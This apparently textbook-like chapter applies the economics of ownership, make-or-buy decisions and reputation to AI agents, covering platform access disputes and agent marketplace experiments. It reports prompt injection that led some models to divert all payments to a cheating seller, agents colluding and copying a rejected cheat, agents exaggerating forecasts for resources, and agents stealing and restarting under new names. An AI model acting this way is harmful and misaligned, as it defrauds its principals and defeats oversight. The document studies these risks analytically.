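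Grossman and Hart applied this to insurance. Some insurance salespeople own the list of clients they build up, while in other cases the insurer owns it. Salespeople who own the list can offer those clients another company's policy, so they have more reason to find clients who will stay. But the insurer then has less reason to spend money on those clients. Grossman and Hart expected salespeople to own the list where renewals depend most on the salespeople's effort.

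### An investment with and without control

Suppose a company that provides a shopping agent can adapt it to one online store. An investment of i costs the provider i²/2 and creates a joint value of 8i for the provider and the store. They can't write i into a contract, so they bargain over the value after the provider has invested.

Once the provider has invested i, a little more investment costs it i per unit, so it stops when i equals what it keeps per unit. If the store controls access, the provider can earn nothing without the store's consent, and an even split gives the provider 4i. If the provider controls access and can create 4i without the store's help, it keeps that 4i plus half of the remaining 4i, or 6i in all.

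| | Provider keeps | Provider invests | Value created | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 8i | 8 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| Store controls access | 4i | 4 | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| Provider controls access | 6i | 6 | 48 | 18 | 30 |

Moving control to the provider raises its profit from 8 to 18 but cuts the store's from 16 to 12. The store would therefore want more than 4 in advance to give up control. If the provider has the money, it could pay that and still gain.

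Control affects investment only if the outside option grows with the investment. If the provider could always earn 10 elsewhere, it would get 10 + (8i - 10)/2 = 4i + 5, and would still invest 4. For the same reason, the aquarium's supplier gains nothing from owning the adapted tool, which nobody else wants.

The store usually has to invest too, for instance in fraud detection. Suppose it can spend j²/2 to add another 8j of value. If it controlled access, it could create 4j without the provider.

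| Who can use the access alone | Provider invests | Store invests | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 6 | 4 | 54 |
| Store | 4 | 6 | 54 |
| Neither, without the other's consent | 4 | 4 | 48 |

Giving one side more control takes control away from the other. If the store's investment mattered more, adding 12j in total and 6j without the provider, the total would be 91.5 under store control and 84 under provider control. Under the theory, control should therefore go to the side whose investment matters more. Giving both sides a veto is the worst arrangement in the table because it leaves neither with an outside option.

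These results depend on how the parties bargain, as David de Meza and Ben Lockwood showed in 1998. The example assumes that the provider keeps earning its 4i while the two sides argue. If it could get the 4i only by leaving the store for good, its threat to leave would add nothing, since an even split already gives it 4i. It would then invest 4 whoever controlled access. An agent that can keep shopping through its user's browser during a dispute therefore gains from control, while one that has to move to another store may not.

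### Assets in deals between agents

Most deals between agents involve several assets, and different companies may control them. The table lists some decisions that a contract can easily leave open.

| Asset | Open decision | Investment at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Account and credentials | May an agent log in for the account holder? | Adapting the agent to that service |
| Interface | May its operator change or close it? | Connectors that depend on it |
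| Stored memory | May the client take it to another provider? | The client's time spent teaching the agent |
| Data | May the provider train other models on it? | Collecting and cleaning the data |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Who decides when to update or retire the model? | Fine-tuning for one client |

Stored memory resembles the list of insurance clients. A client that can take the agent's memory to another provider is less exposed to hold-up, so it has more reason to teach the agent well. Legal title may not be enough, though. If a client owns its records but only the provider's software can read them, its outside option is hardly better than if the provider owned them.

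Unlike a factory, a memory file can be copied, so both sides can have one. Suppose the provider and the client both invest, as in the second example, and each has a usable copy. The provider can then create 4i alone and the client 4j. They split the rest, so the provider keeps 6i + 2j and the client 2i + 6j. Each invests 6, and the total net gain is 60, compared with 54 when only one side has control. A right to export the memory can therefore be better than giving either side sole control.

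Giving each side a copy works only if one side's copy doesn't reduce the value of the other's. A dataset seller loses sales if its buyer can resell the file, and a client will teach an agent less if the provider can use the lessons to serve the client's competitors. The power to refuse access also can't be duplicated, since a store either can keep an agent out or can't.

### Skill that another party can own

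Hart and Moore's theory covers machines, buildings and other assets that exist apart from people, because nobody can own a person's skill. A firm can buy every machine in a workshop, but it loses the skill of any worker it dismisses. Workers therefore keep some bargaining power, which gives them a reason to learn.

An AI agent's skill lies in its model weights, instructions and memory. A company can own all of these, so the people who pay for the skill may not control it. Suppose a client spends a year correcting a rented agent's mistakes. A human assistant could take what they had learned to one new employer, but the agent's provider can put what the agent learned into a thousand copies and rent them to the client's competitors. The provider can also threaten to withdraw the original agent unless the client pays more.

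On the other hand, one firm can now own everything the work requires. If it also makes all the investments, it keeps the full 8i and invests 8, the best level in the example. This was impossible while the work depended on a skilled person who could leave. Sole ownership still fails if someone else's effort matters. For example, a developer that has sold its model outright has no stake in improving it, and nobody can own the engineers who know how to improve it.

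A provider can also withdraw an agent's skill and memory from everyone at once. In July 2026 two of China's biggest consumer AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, shut down the agents users had built on them, including tutors and companions with fixed personalities. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) links this to new rules on humanlike AI that took effect on 15 July, although Doubao cited product adjustments. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao let users view and export their agents' information and conversations until it deleted the data on 15 October. Qwen told users they would lose their agents' settings and past conversations.

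An exported conversation helps a user rebuild an agent elsewhere, but it doesn't include the model that gave the agent its skill. The new rules exempted workplace agents, but a business that rents its agent could also lose access to the model unless its contract covers withdrawal.

### Delegation rights

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) apply the property-rights theory to a user who wants an AI agent to operate an online account. The user may already shop or send messages through the account by hand. Zhang and Xu ask who should decide whether software may do the same on the user's behalf.

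They define a delegation right as the account holder's right to authorise an agent to do this, under four conditions. The user can revoke the permission at any time. The user remains the account holder. The agent can do nothing that the user could not do. The right covers only how the user exercises existing permissions, so it gives the agent no claim to the platform's servers or to a special interface. It differs from data portability, since a platform can let users export their data while still banning agents from their accounts.

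In the model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before they bargain. The user sets up and monitors tasks, the provider adapts its agent and makes it comply with the platform's requirements, and the platform invests in infrastructure and security. Each investment makes the others more valuable. Automated use can also cause harm, such as fraud or leaks of private data, and the expected harm falls as the provider invests more.

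The parties divide the gain by the Shapley value. This gives each party the average of what it adds to the total, taken over every order in which the three could join the deal. Suppose one rule lets the user and the provider create x without the platform's cooperation, and another lets them create nothing without it. Under the first rule, the user and the provider each get x/6 more than under the second, and the platform gets x/3 less.

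Zhang and Xu compare three rules:

- Under platform control, the platform can refuse any agent, so x is zero. The user and the provider expect to lose part of their return and invest less.
- Under user control, the platform cannot stop the user from delegating. Investment rises, but the provider still bears only part of the harm its agent may cause, so it spends too little on preventing it.
- Under certified delegation, the platform cannot refuse an agent merely because it is automated, provided that the agent meets a published safety standard. The platform can still refuse any agent that does not.

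They illustrate the rules with a simulation whose numbers they chose rather than estimated from any market.

| Rule | Provider's investment | Total net gain | Shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.89 | 10.90 | |
| Platform control | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

Moving control from the platform to the user has little effect here, partly because the provider gets only a sixth of what it and the user could create together without the platform. Certification has a much larger effect, because meeting the standard takes nearly twice as much investment.

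That larger gain depends on a strong assumption. The model uses a single number for the provider's investment in both useful skills and safety, so a provider that spends more to pass the safety test also becomes better at shopping. In practice, the provider might buy better audit logs and improve nothing else. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that the model cannot separate the two effects.

The provider might also choose not to certify. Zhang and Xu note that the best standard requires more investment than the provider would willingly make, and suggest subsidies or lower access fees. Their formulas imply that the provider would end up with about 1.07 if it met the standard and 1.34 if it didn't, before paying for certification. Some published figures also don't fit the formulas. For example, the best investments should produce an output of about 16.8 before costs, but the paper reports 12.39. The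 direction of the results is therefore more reliable than their size. Platform control reduced the provider's investment in all 14 variants of the model that Zhang and Xu tried, and certification gave the best result in 13.

Whether the platform or the user should have control depends on the setting. In one exercise, Zhang and Xu raised the baseline risk and assumed that only 15% of the provider's investment under user control went into security. User control was then better in about 54% of the cases, and platform control in the rest. Platform control did better where the platform's own investment mattered more.

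The paper also simulates two cases based on real disputes. In the shopping case, based on Amazon and Perplexity, user control did somewhat better than platform control. In the messaging case, based on WeChat and Doubao, the two were nearly equal, because messages contain information from people who never agreed to the use of an agent, and the platform's protection of identity and privacy matters more. Certification did best in both, cutting the shortfall from 20.2% to 9.6% in the shopping case and from 17.4% to 11.4% in the messaging case. Almost all of the improvement came from higher investment rather than lower risk. The paper also gives these results in billions of dollars, but those amounts depend on an assumed market size and are not estimates of what either dispute costs.

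Whoever certifies agents gains power over which ones get access. A platform knows its own systems best but may refuse to certify agents that compete with its own. A government agency has less reason to favour anyone but may be too slow to keep up with new agents. Zhang and Xu lean towards independent auditors under public supervision, especially where the platform competes with the agents. They would also set stricter standards for agents that make payments or send messages than for agents that compare products.

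### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026 Amazon won a court order against it, but the order never took effect because courts put it on hold during the appeal, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order.

The case turned on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under US hacking law. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. On the evidence before the court, those servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, and called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

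The ruling gave users less than a delegation right. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that it covers only hacking law and the facts of this case. The court notes in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to FindLaw (2026). The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

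Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The August ruling was limited to the evidence then before the court, so new facts could change the result.

The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a message saying an unauthorised agent violated the terms they had accepted. Amazon's spokesperson said that such services should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", which is in effect a claim to platform control.

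Amazon objected on security grounds that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse cannot see users' passwords, which it keeps in secure storage. An independent auditor could check both points, and under certified delegation Amazon could refuse Muse if it failed the audit. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its shop's personalised recommendations. Under Zhang and Xu's rule, it could not exclude a certified agent on such commercial grounds.

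The ruling and the block show how far legal rights can differ from practical control. Perplexity won in court, but the ruling didn't require Amazon to admit any agent, and Amazon could still block one by technical means. A provider that adapts its agent to Amazon therefore risks losing that investment. The companies might agree on a price for access, and *Amazon’s fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) lists how money will change hands as an open question.

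### WeChat and Doubao

The Chinese dispute has so far not led to a comparable court ruling. In December 2025, ByteDance introduced an assistant that could operate apps on a prototype phone made by Nubia. Users soon reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, closed unexpectedly when the assistant ran it. WeChat said that it had taken no specific action and that the assistant may have triggered the app's existing security controls.

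ByteDance has since published a protocol that lets each app developer allow or refuse the assistant for a whole app, a single page or a particular action. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026) reports that 151 apps had refused by mid-October 2026. They included WeChat and 64 other apps linked to Tencent, 23 linked to Alibaba, and two large Chinese banks. The AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi also refused. The list gives no reasons, so it's unclear how many developers were worried about security and how many wanted to keep out a competitor.

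ByteDance promised that its assistant would not operate any app whose developer had refused, but it planned to extend the assistant gradually to others. The assistant may therefore operate the app of a developer that hasn't responded. ByteDance has given itself the right to decide on access in those cases, although any developer can reclaim that decision by filling in a form.

Tencent admits some agents on its own terms. *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026) describes a feature that lets phone makers' built-in assistants send WeChat messages and start calls. Honor had introduced it on some phones by June 2026. The Financial Times reported that Tencent was also building its own agent for WeChat. These alternatives strengthen Tencent's bargaining position. In Zhang and Xu's model, the more value the platform can create with a provider's agent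 without the user's own investment, the smaller the user's share.

### Other incentives and the value of access

Ownership is only one of the incentives that affect a provider's work. In *The Firm as an Incentive System* (1994), Holmström and Milgrom argued that ownership, pay and freedom from rules have to fit together. Suppose a client pays a provider for each invoice its agent processes, using a customer database that the client owns. This draws effort away from unpaid work, such as correcting errors in the database. If the provider owned the database, it would bear the loss from letting the records decay, so paying per invoice would do less damage. But if the provider owned the database and received flat pay, it could end up improving the database and neglecting the invoices.

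Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that access, meaning the ability to use or work with a critical resource, can motivate people better than ownership. Suppose a provider owns a general model worth 24 to one client and 20 to other buyers. The provider can spend 3 to specialise the model, which would then be worth 36 to the client but only 8 to the other buyers.

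If the provider doesn't specialise the model, it gets 20 plus half of the remaining 4, or 22. If it does, it gets 8 plus half of the remaining 28, minus the cost of 3, or 19. It therefore doesn't specialise the model, although doing so would raise the total from 24 to 36, a gain of 9 after the cost. Ownership discourages the investment because it lets the provider profit from keeping the model attractive to others.

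Now suppose the client owns the model and the provider only has access to it. The client can use the general version alone, but needs the provider's engineers to run the specialised one. The provider can bargain only over the extra 12, and it gets half, which is 6. It earns 6 - 3 = 3 by specialising the model and nothing otherwise, so it invests.

This depends on the client continuing to need the engineers. If the client can copy the specialised weights and run them without help, the provider loses its 3 and has no reason to start.

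## Buying from another agent or doing the work in-house

A client can also avoid depending on an outside provider by running a subagent, an agent with the same owner as the client. Firms have long faced this choice with human workers. In 1937 Ronald Coase pointed out that economists took for granted which work a firm did itself and which it bought. He argued that using a market has transaction costs, and that a firm does work itself when managing it costs less than those costs.

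Oliver Williamson turned this idea into predictions about particular transactions. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he explains that buying works well for generic goods. Doing the work in-house becomes the better choice as buyer and supplier come to depend on each other and have to change their plans.

### What decides between buying and making

Three features of a task matter most in deciding whether to buy it from another agent or do it in-house. The first is how specific the investment is to one client. Twenty agents may compete to connect a client's stock system to its suppliers, but after a year the winner knows the system and the other nineteen would have to learn it from scratch. Tadelis and Williamson (2012) call this change from many possible suppliers to very few the "fundamental transformation".

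Uncertainty is another factor. Dependence would do little harm if a contract could specify what to do in every event. It can do harm when something unforeseen requires both sides to adjust and one of them insists on the contract's exact terms because it gains by doing so.

The effect of frequency is less clear. If a subagent costs 200 to set up and saves 1 per job, it pays for itself only after 200 jobs. But an outside supplier wants to keep a client with 200 jobs to give out.

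When a firm buys from an independent supplier, each keeps its own profits, so both work hard to cut costs, but neither can order the other to adjust when circumstances change. If the firm does the work itself, a manager with authority over both stages of production can order the change, though each stage has less reason to cut costs. Tadelis and Williamson give the example of Boeing, which relied unusually heavily on outside suppliers for its 787 aircraft. The suppliers were preoccupied with their own problems, production fell badly behind, and in 2009 Boeing bought the company that made the fuselage.

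The option between the two is a long-term contract with extra safeguards, such as audits, duties to share information and a private procedure for disputes. Tadelis and Williamson mention a coal supply agreement that ran for thirty-two years.

This theory overlaps with the property-rights theory of ownership and investment, but it places the main loss in later disputes rather than in earlier investment. Suppose the aquarium replaces its tanks when the tool is half finished, and a redesign costing 2 would preserve the extra 12 in value. Property-rights theorists usually assume that the parties will agree on the redesign, and ask how the expected split of the gain affected what the supplier spent beforehand. Williamson also counts what the parties lose while they argue. If each day of delay costs the aquarium 1, a ten-day dispute uses up the whole gain of 10, even if it ends in agreement.

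The theory has held up well with human firms. Researchers published more than 900 empirical papers on it between 1980 and 2004, and Tadelis and Williamson report that most studies find buying does worse as tasks become more specific or complex. But these studies usually can't measure how much the costs of each arrangement change, which a firm would need to know before replacing a supplier with a subagent.

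### A translation, a data feed and a deep integration

A simplified version of Tadelis and Williamson's model shows how the features combine. Let p be the chance that an unforeseen change forces the parties to rework their deal, and s the chance that the client can't easily replace the supplier when this happens. The client is in trouble only if both occur, which has probability x = p × s if the two are independent.

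Suppose that in this case haggling and delay cost 40% of the job's value if the client buys on the open market, 25% under a long-term contract, and 10% if a subagent does the work. The contract also costs 2% to write and administer, and the subagent costs 9% to set up and supervise. If x is the probability of this case, the expected costs, as percentages of the job's value, are 40x, 2 + 25x and 9 + 10x. These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of doing the work.

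| Task | p | s | Open market | Long-term contract | Subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off translation | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Recurring data feed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Deep integration | 0.9 | 0.8 | 28.8 | 20.0 | 16.2 |

For the translation, say of a product manual into Portuguese, the client can choose among many agents and will probably never need the same one again. If the chosen agent fails, the client can hire another. Buying is therefore the obvious choice unless the client's own agent already runs on a model that translates well, a situation that hardly arises with human translators. In that case, the 9% for setting up a subagent shrinks to almost nothing, and the client can compare the market price with its own computing cost. A client that can't read Portuguese has to get the translation checked whether it buys or not, but only an outside operator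 can profit by secretly using a cheaper model.

The data feed is likely to need repairs, since the retailer may redesign its website or block automated visitors. A supplier that serves fifty clients can spread the cost of each repair over all of them, whereas a subagent's owner pays the full amount. But the client's planning software comes to depend on the supplier's format, which makes switching harder. A long-term contract could require the supplier to use a standard format, give notice of interruptions and refund missing days. Keeping a second supplier on a small order would lower s further.

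An agent that reads a manufacturer's stock records, places orders and asks staff for approval must be updated whenever the systems it uses or the staff rules change. Few of these changes are predictable, and a new supplier would need months to learn the systems. If the manufacturer uses its own subagent, it can order an update the same afternoon without first agreeing on a price. The manufacturer may still rent the underlying model from an outside company, which could withdraw it or raise its price.

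### How agents lower the costs of using markets

Shahidi and colleagues expect much cheaper search, bargaining and contracting to change these comparisons and significantly shift what firms make and what they buy. An agent can ask hundreds of suppliers for quotes at once. It can also negotiate for months, since the only expense is computing. Their example is an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027.

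Shahidi and colleagues also describe frictions that agents could make worse. When AI makes it easy to write a tailored job application, employers receive so many that they find it harder to pick the right person. The same congestion could occur in a marketplace for agents. If a thousand agents bid for a $30 job and it costs five cents to read each bid properly, the client would spend $50 on reading. They expect platforms to respond by charging for actions that used to be free. The internet company Cloudflare, for instance, already lets website owners charge agents for each visit.

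Sellers may also hide their prices in more sophisticated ways to counter better-informed buyers. Price differences largely persisted after the arrival of the internet, although many economists had expected it to remove most of them by making comparison easy.

Other costs may not fall at all. Lower bargaining costs don't make a security audit easier to check. Disputes could even cost more in total, because agents will make more deals. If an agent makes a thousand small purchases a month and 1% of them end in a dispute that costs $50 to settle, disputes cost $500 a month. That is 50 cents per purchase, or a sixth of the price of a $3 job.

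Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, doubts that firms will soon replace in-house work with very detailed contracts. Someone would have to sign a 20,000-page contract that no human could understand, and it is unclear whether that person should be liable for it. Bryan also imagines a car manufacturer whose agent buys a part that will need modifications over time. The agent has to know what the rest of the company is trying to do, and some employees may mislead it because its choice affects their careers. These difficulties arise inside the buyer's own firm, so a subagent would face them too.

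### What happened in two test markets

Easy search helps a buyer only if its agent uses the results well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested this in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent looked for one to three items, such as a dish, and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. It could search, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. A purchase was worth nothing to the customer if it lacked even one required item or feature.

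GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when they were given the three best-matching businesses. With a more realistic keyword search, the leading models did worse, but still better than a buyer that picks the cheapest business with the right menu and doesn't check its other features.

Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning), and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

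The agents also tended to take the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

This habit can be expensive. Suppose five suppliers can do a job equally well and their prices are spread evenly at random between 10 and 20. The first offer averages 15 and the lowest averages about 11.7, so an agent that takes the first offer pays about 3.3 too much on average. Suppliers also have more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices. The buyer could avoid this with an ordinary program that collects offers until a deadline and only then shows them to the agent.

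Some businesses in the experiment tried to manipulate the customers' agents with invented awards, fake reviews or text disguised as a system instruction (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all payments to the cheating business. These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may choose better and resist more tricks, but sellers will keep looking for new tricks.

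In Project Deal, Anthropic studied a different risk of trading through agents, that the other side's agent may be better. It ran one market in which its staff really exchanged goods, and three simulated copies. In two of the copies, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest Claude model at the time.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

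People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

When one agent buys from another, each side has a reason to pay for a stronger model just to keep up with the other in negotiating the price. A better price only moves money from one side to the other, but the spending on stronger models is a cost of using the market. Doing the work in-house with a subagent avoids that cost because a subagent doesn't negotiate a price with its owner.

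### Larger firms or smaller ones

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives reasons to expect that agents will lead firms to do more work in-house and grow, though firms should buy more and shrink if agents mainly make markets cheaper to use. Agents can share information almost instantly, whereas people pass on only part of what they know, and slowly. Firms have to monitor people because people dislike work, but developers might design agents that don't shirk. Agents also produce data as they work, which a firm can use to improve every agent it runs. The paper cites a model in which falling costs of organisation suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms active in many industries.

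Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict that firms will break up in fields where knowledge changes fast, if standards emerge and clients can switch systems cheaply. An outside specialist can keep its agent up to date for many clients at once. Shared protocols also make it easier to combine specialists. Connecting each of 100 providers separately to every other means maintaining 4,950 connections, whereas with a common protocol each provider needs only one. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds such systems.

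Their prediction depends on the cost of checking. They argue that a firm assembled from outside agents is stable only if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of providers involved. Suppose the number of providers on a task rises from 4 to 16. If the checking cost grows with the square root of that number, the cost doubles. But if errors appear where two providers' work meets and someone has to check every pair, the number of checks rises from 6 to 120.

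The choice between buying and working in-house depends on which costs fall more, so both predictions can be right about costs and still be wrong about firms. If every cost in the earlier example's table halves, the client still buys the translation, signs a long-term contract for the data feed and uses a subagent for the integration. If only the outside costs halve, a long-term contract for the integration costs 10% and the subagent still costs 16.2%, so the client buys the integration too. If only the in-house costs halve, a subagent can supply the data feed for 5.5%, compared with 7% under the contract, so the client moves the data feed in-house.

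### When subagents want different things

Bringing work in-house doesn't guarantee that the agents doing it will pursue the same goal. Suppose a firm has one subagent that buys parts and another that manages deliveries to customers. A cheap supplier charges 10 but is late 20% of the time, and a late part costs the firm 30. The expected total is 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16, so a reliable supplier that charges 14 is better. If the firm scores the buying agent only on price, it will choose the cheap supplier. If the firm scores the delivery agent only on punctuality, that agent would prefer the reliable supplier even at 25, which is 9 more than the expected total for the cheap one.

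The owner can fix this by scoring both subagents on the total cost. Two independent firms would have to agree on such a change, settle who pays for it and write it into a contract. An owner can also read both agents' records and shut either of them down without asking a court. Common ownership thus makes a conflict easier to deal with, but the owner still has to notice it.

A large firm could always do at least as well as several small ones if its owner could run each subagent as an independent business and intervene only when there was something to gain. Tadelis and Williamson give three reasons why this fails in human firms. The owner may promise a division its own profits, but the owner controls the accounts and can shift those profits elsewhere. The division's managers no longer own their equipment, so they may look after it less well. Owners who can intervene also tend to do so too often.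 Tadelis and Williamson warn that combining strong incentives with strong central control is likely to cause conflict.

Some of these problems look milder with software, since a subagent has no salary to lose and no equipment to neglect. But doing the work in-house also removes the outside supplier's incentive to improve. A company that sells a translation agent loses customers if a rival's agent is better, while an in-house team's only customer can't easily leave. The people who run the subagents still have careers and budgets to protect, so they may put effort into swaying decisions in their own favour, which economists call influence costs. If a firm gives the most computing power to whichever subagent forecasts the largest gain, each team has a reason to let its agent exaggerate.

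The owner also doesn't fully control its agents' goals. Hadfield and Koh stress that developers can't be sure what their agents are really optimising, and that agents might cheat together in ways people can't detect. In Vaid's experiment, agents copied a teammate's cheat even when the shared record marked it as rejected.

Running everything on one model creates another risk. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same agent may make the same mistakes. Suppose a subagent makes an error and two checkers each have a 10% chance of missing it. Both miss it only 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies that always fail on the same cases, in which case the second check adds nothing. A firm that does its most specific work in-house may therefore still want to buy the checking from a supplier that uses a different model.

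## Cooperation through repetition, reputation and mediators

A supplier that checks a client's work every month has a reason to be careful even if no court could tell a careful check from a careless one, because a client that notices carelessness can stop ordering. Economists call an agreement a relational contract when the parties keep it to preserve the value of future dealings, without an outside enforcer. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, a 2025 paper on academic labour, applies the idea to research assistants who accept low pay in return for an honest reference. No court would enforce the professor's side of that agreement, but a professor who breaks it will find it harder to attract good assistants.

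### When future business outweighs cheating

Let t be what a party gains by cheating once, s what cooperation is worth to it in each round, and d the chance that there will be another round. Suppose that cooperation ends for good once anyone cheats. The cheater then loses s in the next round with probability d, again in the round after that with probability d², and so on. The expected loss is s × (d + d² + d³ + ...), which equals s × d/(1 - d), so cooperation holds if

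s × d/(1 - d) ≥ t

The fraction d/(1 - d) is the expected number of further rounds. If t and s are both 1, there must be at least one further round on average, so d must be at least 1/2.

Suppose the aquarium needs a new tool every season and promises to pay 11 for each adapted one, which earns it 22 - 11 = 11 per tool. Once the supplier has adapted a tool, the aquarium can save 10 by paying only 1, but from then on the supplier will make plain tools, on which the aquarium earns 9. Cheating therefore gains the aquarium 10 once and loses it 2 every season afterwards, so it keeps its promise only if d is at least 5/6. A price of 9 would be easier to sustain, because the aquarium would save 8 by cheating and lose 4 a season, so d would need to be only 2/3. At a price of 15, the aquarium would earn just 7 per tool and would prefer plain ones, however long the relationship lasted.

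Relational contracts are useful where formal ones fail because the two sides only need to see whether the tool fits, not prove it to anyone. Sajja and Zimmermann similarly prove that sufficiently patient parties can keep the contracts in ContractSim without an enforcer if they deal with each other indefinitely and always learn whether either side broke the terms. In their experiments, telling the models to expect further dealings with the same partner helped reduce breaches.

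Ending cooperation for good is a harsh response to a caterer whose ingredients failed to arrive. With t = s = 1 and d = 0.8, refusing to cooperate for two rounds is enough to deter cheating. A cheater loses only 0.8 on average from one round without cooperation, but loses 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 from two, which is more than it gained by cheating.

### Cheap names

Agents that will never meet again can still cooperate if future partners learn how each has behaved. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as a valuable asset that an agent puts up as collateral in brief encounters. But an agent can lose this collateral only if future partners can link it to its past behavior.

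Suppose a cheater has a probability q of returning under a new name that nobody connects with the old one, and others then treat it as well as before. Its expected loss falls to (1 - q) × s × d/(1 - d), so reputation does not deter cheating at all if q = 1. With t = s = 1 and d = 0.8, the expected loss is 4 × (1 - q), and cooperation requires q to be at most 0.75.

When agents can escape a bad reputation by changing names, a market can respond by treating newcomers badly. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models strangers who meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma and can look up what each name has done before. If names are permanent, players can cooperate almost fully by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If players can change names freely, they can require newcomers to cooperate with established players, who often cheat them in return,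 so that changing names is no longer worthwhile.

Honest newcomers pay these dues too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheaters. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better than one with dues in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Each player loses about half the value of one round of cooperation. That is 5% of the value of full cooperation for players who stay ten rounds on average, and 14% for those who stay four. A new agent might pay its dues by working cheaply or delivering before it gets paid.

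An entry fee could replace the dues, but it would keep some honest players out. Suppose a player gains 1 by cheating and about 10 by playing honestly over its whole stay. The fee would have to be 100 to deter a wealthy player who values money a hundredth as much as a poor player does, and no poor player would pay that for a place worth 10.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an intermediary that gives each person only one special name in each market. With a cryptographic signature, the intermediary can certify the name without learning which name belongs to whom. A cheater can come back under an ordinary name, but nobody will trust it. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to certify principals, because one principal can run any number of copies of an agent.

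### What copying and restarting do to a reputation

Copies that share one name can all cheat before its reputation suffers, just as they can cheat many buyers behind a single bond. If ten copies cheat before the first complaint appears, they gain 10 in total. They still lose only 4, as in the example above, because they would usually make only one deal per round under that name.

An agent's good record may also be weak evidence about the software now running under its name, because the operator can replace the model with a cheaper one or sell the name. Under ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, identities are transferable tokens.

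Even an agent with a long record may have more reason to cheat as its reputation improves. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out that a better reputation brings an agent more future income to lose but also more money to steal. Suppose an agent earns a 10% fee on the money it handles and could steal 80% of it. If the chance of another round is always d = 0.8, the agent can expect five rounds including the present one, so staying honest is worth half the amount it handles per round. If restarting under a new name costs 60 and the new name earns nothing for a long time, stealing is worth more than staying honest once the agent handles more than about 200 per round.

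| Money handled per round | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 740 |

Stealing becomes more profitable than honesty once the agent handles more than 200. A fee of 20% would make honesty more profitable at any amount, as would a deposit of 30% of the money handled, which the agent loses if it steals. But Gatta and colleagues note that deposits also make honest work more expensive and can change how much effort an agent puts into quality.

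The records themselves may be false. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ERC-8004, which had more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May 2026. Almost anyone can review an agent there without showing that they have dealt with it, and at least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain came with no such evidence. An agent's owner is not allowed to review it, but can easily do so from a new account.

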